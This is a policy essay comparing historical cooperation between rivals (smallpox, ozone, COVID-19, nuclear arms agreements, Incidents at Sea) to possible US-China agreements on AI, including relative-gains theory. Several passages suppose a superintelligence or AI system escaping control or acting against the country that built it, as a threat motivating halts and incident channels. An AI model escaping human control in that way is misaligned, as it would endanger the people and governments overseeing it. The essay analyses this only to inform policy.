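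Zhdanov's visit was part of Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West, so the proposal came during a slight easing of tension. But Manela also treats it as a Cold War move. The United States was paying for a WHO malaria campaign in which the Soviet Union had no role, and Moscow wanted to take the initiative. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, report intense diplomatic bargaining over the Soviet proposal, which passed by majority vote. American delegates kept conspicuously quiet. For several years the smallpox programme had $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field.

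The United States changed its mind about smallpox eradication in 1965, as its relations with the Soviet Union worsened over Vietnam. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT, and American epidemiologists had come to see smallpox as the easier target. According to Manela, Lyndon Johnson's advisers also wanted an inexpensive and uncontroversial way to repair the country's image in poorer countries. Officials presented such programmes to the American public as a way of fighting communism. The rivalry therefore helped bring the United States into the campaign, which neither Rumer's pattern nor the argument from shared danger would lead one to expect.

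The WHO intensified its smallpox eradication programme in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. It recorded the last natural case in 1977 and certified eradication in 1980. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. The United States gave $25 million directly to the programme, out of a total cost of $98 million, and was also the largest donor to the WHO's own budget. Neither contribution weakened the donor against its rival. The vaccine was over 150 years old, and both countries had already stopped smallpox from spreading at home.

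Compliance fell mostly to the countries where people still caught smallpox, and they supplied most of the 150,000 or more health workers. The disease made checking easier because nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, only people with symptoms passed it on, and it could not survive in animals. If a careful search found no rashes, that was good evidence that a district was clear. Vaccinating everyone proved impractical, so staff looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. They kept this up through civil war in Nigeria and the war that created Bangladesh. Some of the methods were ugly, including night raids to vaccinate people by force.

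According to Manela, American and Soviet political leaders largely ignored the campaign after approving it, and health officials ran it. Donald Henderson, the American who led the programme from Geneva, gave the Soviet Union credit for starting it and dealt with faulty batches of Soviet vaccine in private. The WHO could take the credit that neither government wanted to concede to the other. Henderson later remembered only one Cold War quarrel, over a quotation from the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, but Manela finds a more fragile relationship in the archives.

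CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, written with the Brookings Institution, uses the campaign as a case study for cooperation between the United States and China today. But the WHO's role and political leaders' inattention might both be hard to reproduce for AI. Trump and Xi discuss AI at their summits, and each regards it as central to national power, so scientists who agree on tests for dangerous models are unlikely to have as much freedom as Henderson did.

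### The Soviet smallpox weapon

While Soviet factories were supplying the vaccine, the Soviet military was working on the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, later said that the military kept large stocks of smallpox during the campaign and after it. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then expanded its weapons research.

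In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three of them died. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox and was supplying the WHO's campaign, but it hid the outbreak from the WHO. A retired Soviet general later said that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused the outbreak, though not everyone accepts this explanation.

The campaign's success made smallpox a more dangerous weapon. Countries stopped routine vaccination as the disease disappeared, so each year more people had no immunity. Eradication protected everyone from natural smallpox, but it also gave any government that secretly kept the virus a less protected population to attack. Zhdanov's proposal was still a good bargain for the United States, since natural smallpox had been killing millions and the Soviet military could have worked on the virus anyway. But the Americans would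 have been wrong to take Soviet help against the disease as evidence of restraint with the weapon.

The smallpox campaign is good evidence that enemies can work together against a shared danger even while one of them prepares to use it as a weapon. Washington and Beijing might likewise cooperate to prevent AI accidents while their armed forces adopt similar systems. But the campaign never required either superpower to give up anything of military value, so it is poor evidence that the two countries would give up those systems.

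### COVID-19 and the dispute over its origins

In early January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in a public database. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that this helped researchers develop vaccines quickly. Relations between the United States and China were already poor after two years of trade war, and within months officials in each country were blaming the other for the pandemic.

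The most bitter dispute has been over where the virus came from. According to the WHO (2025), its advisory group of 27 experts asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. China has not supplied them. The group thought the available evidence pointed towards the virus spreading from animals, but could not rule out a laboratory leak. The American government has gone further, with an official page entitled *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19* (2025). *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries reopened the dispute in July 2026.

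Unlike the ozone negotiators, China would have had to hand over information that might show it was responsible for millions of deaths. Even if the virus came from an animal market, the records could show that officials had been slow or dishonest. Chinese officials may not know what the records would show, or may expect hostile foreigners to misuse them, so they may resist openness even if China has nothing to hide and would benefit from it. Outsiders can detect CFCs from a secret factory because the gases drift across borders, but they cannot see laboratory records unless China shares them.

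The quarrel has also damaged the WHO, through which the two countries might have cooperated. Trump first moved to leave it in 2020, Joe Biden reversed the decision, and Trump announced a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists among the government's reasons the WHO's lack of independence from political influence and its early praise for China. It also says that China refused to hand over early sequences and laboratory information, much the same material the WHO's experts had been requesting.

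When the United States left the World Health Organization, American officials had not worked out how to replace data from other countries that could give early warning of an outbreak, according to Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026). The government accepted this loss even though it had just lived through a pandemic. This is a reason to doubt that an AI accident would frighten Washington and Beijing into cooperating, since fear can also lead them to argue about whose fault it was.

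### The Pandemic Agreement

Other countries did try to learn from the pandemic together. The WHO's members adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. They managed this only by postponing the most difficult part, an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous new pathogens and what they will receive in return. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex.

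The main division is between rich and poor countries. NPR reports that richer governments want scientists to have quick and easy access to the data. Poorer ones remember their long wait for COVID-19 vaccines and want a firm guarantee that a country which shares a sample will receive the drugs and vaccines that companies develop from it. Rich countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO. But they oppose making researchers accept conditions before using the data because they say this would slow the science.

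After two weeks of negotiations on the annex in November 2026, a Brazilian ambassador quoted in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) saw considerable progress on both access and benefits. Members now aim to finish it in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

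The United States is not part of these talks and is making its own agreements with individual countries. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that objections from the United States and a few other countries also prevented consensus on a broader UN declaration on pandemics in September 2026. The American delegate cited "divisive ideologies" and the unfinished annex, and Italy said that the WHO's recent agreements encroached on national sovereignty. Most governments want a pandemic agreement, but they have still spent a year and a half arguing over who gets what. Hostility between the United States and China therefore explains the fight over COVID-19's origins much better than it explains the delay to the treaty.

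### Which conditions does AI meet?

Four conditions seem to separate the successes from the failure. Three cases are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary, but the conditions suggest which kinds of AI agreement would be easier.

| Condition | Ozone | Smallpox | COVID-19 origins and data | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting pays even if the rival does not act | Yes, for the United States | Yes, for national vaccination; less clearly for a world campaign | Not for a government with damaging records | Often for safety research; doubtful for a halt |
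| The remedy costs little wealth or power | Yes | Yes | Little, apart from blame and loss of secrecy | Yes for warnings; no for a halt |
| Outsiders can see who complies | Yes, with some delay | Yes, mostly | No | Not without new methods of verification |
| Nobody has to accept blame for a disaster | Yes | Yes | No | Yes before an accident; perhaps not after one |

The table leaves out whether the states were on friendly terms because that does not reliably separate the successes from the failures. The smallpox campaign began in earnest during the Vietnam War, while the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which was negotiated after the Cold War had ended. Hostility seems to do the most harm when one side has to take the other's word, as with Wuhan's laboratory records. Rivals can cooperate despite their hostility when the remedy is inexpensive and anyone can see the result.

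Joint research on alignment comes closest to the smallpox campaign. Each side already has its own reason to do it, and other laboratories can test a published method, so no one has to trust its author. Unlike donated vaccine, however, a better alignment method might make a rival stronger.

A halt to AI development looks quite different from the successes on ozone and smallpox. States would give up the military and economic benefits they expect from AI, and companies would have no substitute to sell. A state that stopped alone would remove the danger from its own projects but leave its rival free to continue, and few governments would expect to gain from that. The ozone and smallpox cases are therefore weak evidence that states would agree to a halt, though its advocates often cite them. Advocates would need another reason to think governments would give up so much, or a form of verification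 much faster than the one used to find the secret CFC factories.

An incident channel is harder to use than it looks. Neither side has to give up any AI, but a government that had just lost control of a system would have to admit a dangerous mistake to its rival quickly, perhaps before it understood what had happened. Other countries wanted something similar from China in the winter of 2019 to 2020. The International Health Regulations already required China to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, but its disclosure was incomplete. Such a channel may work better for cyberattacks by criminals, where neither government is at fault, than for the loss of control that most worries its supporters.

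## How hostile states dealt with nuclear war and military accidents

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for superintelligence than smallpox or ozone loss, which threatened the superpowers from outside their rivalry. Each superpower built nuclear weapons to gain an advantage over the other and came to fear accidents with them as well as attacks. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to put the whole technology under international control and failed. Between 1963 and 1972 they made four much narrower agreements, at least one of which kept working when relations worsened again.

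### International control of the atom

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve governments to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The wartime allies were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, though relations were probably better than in most of the next 15 years. The United States had about half a dozen bombs and the world's only industrial plants for making more. The Soviet Union had no bombs, but in August 1945 Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one.

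American policy drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written largely by a group under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the group did not think inspection would be enough, because a country with its own reactors and uranium plants could promise to use them peacefully and later switch to making bombs. The group therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil.

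The report deliberately left out penalties. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, this was to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Harry Truman appointed to present the American plan, added penalties. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment. Moscow had made its veto a condition of joining the UN.

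The two governments also disagreed about who should go first. Under the American plan, the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, which meant sending foreigners into the Soviet Union. The United States would then hand over its know-how, plants, uranium and plutonium, and finally its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed almost the reverse. All states would ban atomic weapons, the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of ratification, and each state would pass its own laws against violations. *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt's memoir of his time as scientific adviser to the French delegation, describes this as unilateral American disarmament without any international control.

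Each plan required the other side to give up its protection first. The Soviet Union kept the locations of its factories and bases secret to make them harder for American bombers to attack. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

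The Soviet government later moved towards inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a study of cables from Stalin's files, reports that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspectors in November 1946, after his foreign minister told him the Americans were attacking the lack of them. His approval does not mean he wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Baruch forced a vote on 30 December, although Time reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility. Ten governments voted for a report containing his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

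In June 1947 Gromyko offered more detail. International inspectors would visit mines and plants periodically and investigate suspected violations, while each country kept its own nuclear industry. Goldschmidt thinks this plan closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But the Western majority still wanted international ownership, and the commission gave up in May 1948 after more than 200 meetings. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

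### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The failure was, as Goldschmidt says, a tragedy of mutual distrust, but both governments also wanted the bomb. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on atomic weapons to hold back the Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to a car. On the Soviet side, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb.

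Inspection was a separate obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence. Inspectors looking for a secret bomb plant would also have found targets for American bombers. They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. If so, we cannot tell from this case whether better relations would have been enough, though it suggests they would not.

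Baruch appealed to shared danger much as Greminger now does about AI, but he did not persuade the people who mattered, even though their governments had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and few American officials worried that the Soviets would have a bomb soon. AI has not destroyed a city, so its dangers should be harder to believe in than the bomb's were.

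Supporters of an AI agreement have a good reply to this. An atomic bomb is under its owner's control, so in 1946 it endangered Americans only if someone else got one, and the United States could keep its monopoly for a while at little risk. A superintelligence might act against the country that built it, which would give the leading country a reason for restraint that Truman did not have. But American leaders would have to believe, before they had won the race, that their own laboratories might build such a system.

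Goldschmidt also notes that when only a few bombs existed, the United States could not have hidden a significant number of them. Once each superpower had tens of thousands, nobody could have checked a claim to have destroyed them all. A ban was therefore easiest to verify at the start, when the United States still had a monopoly to lose.

### The narrow agreements

Later agreements were far more modest. Those in the table include an informal halt to nuclear testing and a recent statement by the United States and China on nuclear decisions.

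| Agreement | Relations at the time | What each side gave up | What compliance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal halt to nuclear tests, 1958 | Hostile | All tests, for as long as the other side also stopped | Not testing; others could detect most tests from a distance |
| Hotline, June 1963 | Beginning to ease after the Cuban crisis | Nothing | Keeping the line working |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Easing | Tests in the air, under water and in space | Testing only underground; no inspectors |
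| Nuclear accidents agreement, September 1971 | Détente | Almost nothing | Keeping one's own safeguards and giving honest warnings |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | Détente | Harassing the other side's ships and aircraft | Restraint by crews, and a yearly review |
| US-China statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Hostile, after some repair | Nothing that either was known to want | Nothing that outsiders can check |

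### The hotline

The idea of a direct line between leaders predated the crisis that led to its creation. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the idea to Soviet proposals of 1954 for safeguards against surprise attack. By early 1962 both superpowers had included rapid communications in their drafts of a general disarmament treaty, but nobody expected to sign the treaty, and the idea went no further.

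Messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and after the crisis a direct line between the two governments became a separate proposal. The Soviet Union accepted it in April 1963, before Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University on 10 June, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June. Fear seems to have been enough to bring them to agreement without a thaw, perhaps because neither side had to give anything up. The leaders used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, records that the two governments improved it in 1971 and again in July 1984, when relations were very bad.

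### The test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty dealt with a shared danger, since radioactive fallout drifted over the country that had tested the bomb as well as over others. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. They cite a later government study that tentatively estimated that fallout might have killed more than 11,000 Americans. At the time, the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests were harming anyone's health.

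The superpowers first halted nuclear testing without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, which put pressure on Washington to respond. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect nearly all atmospheric tests and most underground ones above a certain size. Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year if Moscow did too. The halt lasted almost three years, through Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin in November 1958 and the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during another crisis over Berlin.

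This episode counts against the view that rivals never accept limits on weapons while they are hostile. It counts almost as much against critics of that view, because the halt had no inspections or legal force and broke down under the kind of pressure that an AI agreement would have to survive.

Negotiations on a permanent ban stalled over inspection. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send people to look. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and came down to eight or ten, with Kennedy willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered at most two or three, and later withdrew the offer. He suspected spying, but he also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". A state behind in AI might have the same worry. If Beijing let inspectors see how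 far behind its laboratories were, Washington might conclude that it could win.

The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests, which were hard to detect, out of the ban. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), Khrushchev said on 2 July 1963 that a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space would avoid the question of inspections. Negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

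The Americans had proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962 on much the same terms, so something other than the terms must have changed Soviet minds. Burr and Montford credit the better atmosphere after Kennedy's speech. That supports Rumer's view that arms control follows politics, although the thaw was only a few weeks old and followed a severe fright. Both sides also had other reasons to agree. They had just carried out a huge series of tests, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have in 1961. They also had third countries in mind. Kennedy hoped a ban would hinder China's bomb programme, while Khrushchev worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany and, according to the American negotiator Averell Harriman, wanted to isolate China.

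The ban reduced fallout, but it hardly slowed the arms race. To win the support of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have broken the treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which neither superpower publicly criticised the other over possible breaches. The two governments could deal with the shared danger almost separately from their military competition because a bomb explodes just as well underground, without most of the fallout. If engineers found a way to make superintelligence safe without making it less useful, states could similarly deal with its dangers while continuing to compete.

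### Accidents with missiles and ships

In September 1971 the superpowers signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. It came out of the talks, then two years old, that led to their first caps on missiles. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, each party promised to maintain whatever safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use it considered necessary, to warn the other at once if an unexplained nuclear incident created a risk of war, and to announce any missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

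This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for an agreement on loss of control. Its weakness is that each government judges its own safeguards. Decades without a nuclear accident leading to war do not show whether a government would promptly report an accident of its own.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has had far more use. In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships collided, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine suggests that Richard Nixon's early push to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty had by then shown Moscow that he was serious about better relations. Collisions endangered both navies throughout the delay, so shared danger alone was not enough to make Moscow agree to talks.

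Naval staffs negotiated the agreement. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that they needed only two nine-day sessions because the discussion was practical and drew little political attention. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the terms. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, drop objects near them or shine lights at their bridges, and ships that shadow others must keep a safe distance. Complaints go through naval attachés, and delegations meet every year to review them. The agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either navy.

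The American admiral who led the first review, in 1973, told his delegation to show no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. AI officials would find the first instruction hard to follow, because an honest account of how a model escaped control would probably reveal a lot about the model.

### The naval agreement after Afghanistan

Relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, Soviet ships and aircraft harassed an American landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, as it watched an exercise in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted eight violations of the Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) in just over two weeks. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts the argument in Washington over whether to postpone the agreement's annual review, due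 in Moscow that May. A Pentagon lawyer pointed out that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that a delay might let the Soviets claim the agreement was void. The delegation went but refused the usual lavish entertainment, over the protests of its hosts, who said the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were cordial. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the US Navy had likewise changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The year 1983 was one of the worst of the Cold War, and Lehman, who wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet one, did not support arms control for its own sake.

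In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. According to the American fleet commander, quoted in *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the Americans told the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and the Soviets did. At the 1984 review the Soviet delegates were eager to repair the damage. One American delegate thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

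The agreement did not always work. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger protested by cancelling the social events at that year's review, against the Navy's wishes, and the Soviets pulled out of the review. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* complained that he had gained nothing and lost something of proven value. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters Moscow claimed. The agreement was more useful for stopping crews from taking foolish risks than for stopping a government that had decided to take one.

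Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* goes further, arguing that both governments had their own strategic reasons for the agreement and that it changed the form of their competition without easing the tension. Even if this is right, the agreement can still serve as a precedent. It made collisions rarer while the two states stayed hostile, and supporters of an AI incident channel hope for a similar result.

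### American and Chinese military channels

The United States and China have arrangements that look similar on paper but have been much easier to interrupt. The two countries signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998, set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014.

China cancelled talks with the United States between senior commanders, talks on defence policy and the yearly maritime meetings on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It also suspended talks on climate change, although warming endangers China whatever happens to Taiwan. The climate talks resumed after about three months, and the military talks after more than a year.

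On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Secure lines between militaries are meant for incidents like this, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry said the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts, and the two countries' top officers spoke the next month.

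Geography is one likely reason Moscow protected its naval channel while Beijing cut its own. American and Soviet ships harassed each other in many seas, so rules made both fleets safer. American and Chinese forces mostly meet near China, and Chinese officials have long said that the remedy is for the Americans to stay away. They may see rules that make American patrols safer as help with something they want to stop. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes copying the 1972 agreement, adds that coast guard vessels and fishing boats do much of China's harassing, and an agreement between navies would not cover them.

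AI is more like the Soviet case in this respect. Either country's laboratories could have an accident, so each would want to hear from the other. But Beijing refused Austin's call because refusing was an easy way to show anger, not because the line was useless. Calls on the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in 2026 could be refused for the same reason.

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Relations were calmer than in early 2023, but their officials were not discussing nuclear weapons, because China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States had already made the same commitment publicly in 2022, and neither leader was likely to want a machine to make that decision for him. The statement has no means of verification,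 and it is hard to think of one, since the software inside a command system is about as secret as anything a state owns. The statement still shows that the two governments can jointly identify a danger from AI that both would rather avoid.

### Starting, keeping and widening an agreement

The question of whether rivals can cooperate while hostile may mean whether they can start an agreement, keep one going after relations sour, or build a small agreement up into limits on what each side possesses. In the nuclear record, the answer is different for each.

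Rivals have started agreements while relations were hostile when the agreements required very little of them, as with the hotline and the Lima statement. The 1958 halt in nuclear testing required more, but either side could end it at once. Every formal limit on weapons in this group came with at least a brief improvement in relations.

Keeping an agreement going seems easier than starting one. The naval agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the airliner, and was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Agreements that rely on foreign inspectors are more fragile. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would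 still respect the treaty's caps on warheads and missiles, but neither could still confirm that the other was doing so. An AI halt that depended on inspectors could lose them in the same way, and Washington and Beijing would have much less reason to assume that a rival they could not inspect was keeping to the halt.

The evidence that narrow agreements lead to broader ones is the weakest. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) recommends starting with reciprocal risk reduction for AI. Its recommendations include a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in which one state makes a small concession and waits for the other to match it. Kennedy did roughly this in June 1963, when he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and a partial test ban treaty followed within two months. But governments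 did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Kimball and Boese think the 1963 treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the problem. Nobody can say how much the hotline contributed to the missile caps of 1972.

The ability to detect nuclear tests from a distance did more than goodwill to turn talks about testing into a limit. In 1963 each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory, and the negotiators limited the treaty to tests that could be detected this way. Compliance with a limit on training AI systems can't be checked from a distance today. Unless new methods make that possible, such a limit would require on-site inspectors of the kind that Stalin's government offered too late and Khrushchev refused.

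## Fear that the other side will gain more

Even if each side could check that the other was keeping to a limit on AI, one of them might refuse the limit because it would help the rival more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, meaning how much a state gains from an agreement compared with its rival. It is the main theoretical objection to premise 4, which holds that the remedy would not make either side give up an advantage it values more than removing the danger.

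Kenneth Waltz gave the classic statement of this fear in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states that feel insecure ask who will gain more from cooperating, because no world government will protect them if a partner later uses its larger share against them. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) used this idea against scholars who thought international institutions could help self-interested states cooperate. He argued that a state may turn down even a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more.

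### Grieco's formula

Grieco also wrote the idea as a formula. In simplified notation it is

U = g − k(h − g).

Here U is the value of an agreement to a state, g is the state's own gain, h is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. The state signs if U is above zero. If k is zero, it ignores its rival's gain and signs whenever it gains anything itself. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies, and presumably it is much higher between enemies.

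Suppose an agreement would bring a state a gain of 6 and its rival a gain of 10. If k is the weight the state puts on this gap relative to its own gain, the agreement is worth U = 6 − 4k to it, so it signs only if k is below 1.5. Now suppose the agreement also removes a shared danger, which is worth an extra L to each side. Both gains rise by L, but the gap is still 4, so the state signs if k is below (6 + L)/4. If L is 2, this limit rises only to 2. If L is 100, it rises to 26.5, and the state would refuse only if it put at least 26.5 times as much weight on the gap as on its own gain.

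A shared danger therefore weakens the objection in proportion to how much a government values removing that danger. Officials who think of runaway AI as science fiction will set L near zero, even if the danger is real.

The example also makes agreement look easier by keeping the gap at 4 while L rises. An AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it escaped would probably also make a lead over the rival much more valuable. Suppose that L is 100 but the rival's gain, before adding L, rises from 10 to 106. The gap is then 100, and the limit on k falls to 1.06, lower than it was with no shared danger.

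Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that the formula is more lenient than Grieco's verbal rule. In his example, a state would gain 25 from a deal and its partner would gain 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is just above zero, so the state accepts.

Lieshout's more important complaint is that Grieco ignores what happens to a state that refuses. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from their alliance, yet join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Supporters of an AI agreement in effect treat misaligned AI as the common enemy. That works if both governments expect to be destroyed without an agreement, but this enemy does not yet exist, so they can ignore it more easily than an army on the border.

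### When a lead becomes a threat

Grieco's formula does not explain why k is high in some cases and low in others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes the concern about relative gains to the constraints states face. In his account, relative gains matter when a state can use its advantage to attack at an acceptable cost. If war would cost too much, a state has less reason to mind that its rival is gaining more. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares states to companies. Economists assume that a company wants to maximise its profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market. States may likewise want the same things everywhere but worry more about relative gains where attack is easier.

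Nuclear weapons probably make the United States and China worry less about which of them gains more (a lower k). A modest lead in AI would not let either country conquer the other, because the other could still retaliate. A superintelligence might change this if it could find and disable the rival's missiles. Governments are therefore likely to care little about who gains more from an agreement on today's AI systems, but a great deal about who gains more from a halt to superintelligence. This is a problem for supporters of a halt, because the systems most likely to escape control are also the ones that could protect the leading country from retaliation.

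China could also make an American lead in AI less frightening by expanding its nuclear force. In *No Losers*, an essay on nuclear arms control, Perkovich reports that China is doing this partly so that more of its missiles would survive an American first strike, perhaps including cyberattacks. If Beijing trusted its missiles to survive an attack aided by American AI, it might more readily accept second place in AI. So a nuclear build-up, which looks like a sign of worsening relations, could conceivably make an AI agreement easier.

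The number of states matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when there are only two parties, because one state's relative gain is then the other's loss. If there are many states, one that rejects a good deal to hold back a single partner may fall behind all the others. The United States and China are so far ahead of other countries in AI that they are close to Snidal's worst case. However, a freeze between them would let other countries catch up with both, which gives them a common interest in restraining third countries, as Kennedy and Khrushchev had in 1963.

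Grieco rejects these replies in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. He objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and that Powell leaves out other reasons for states to care about unequal gains. Snidal answers with a further proof that his result about the number of states does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Grieco's objection to Powell seems fair for AI, because a lead would bring commercial power and influence over other countries even if nobody could use it in a war.

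### Who gains from a freeze

Lennart Finke estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. How a halt would affect that lead depends on who stops and what they stop doing.

| Arrangement | What happens to the lead | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses alone | China catches up, perhaps within about seven months | The United States |
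| Both stop improving their models | It stays about the same | China, because it stays second; also the United States, if it expected to pull further ahead |
| Both accept the same ceiling on computing power for training | It probably shrinks as China reaches the ceiling | The United States, because much of its advantage is in chips |
| Both promise to stop, but one cheats | It moves in the cheat's favour | The honest side |

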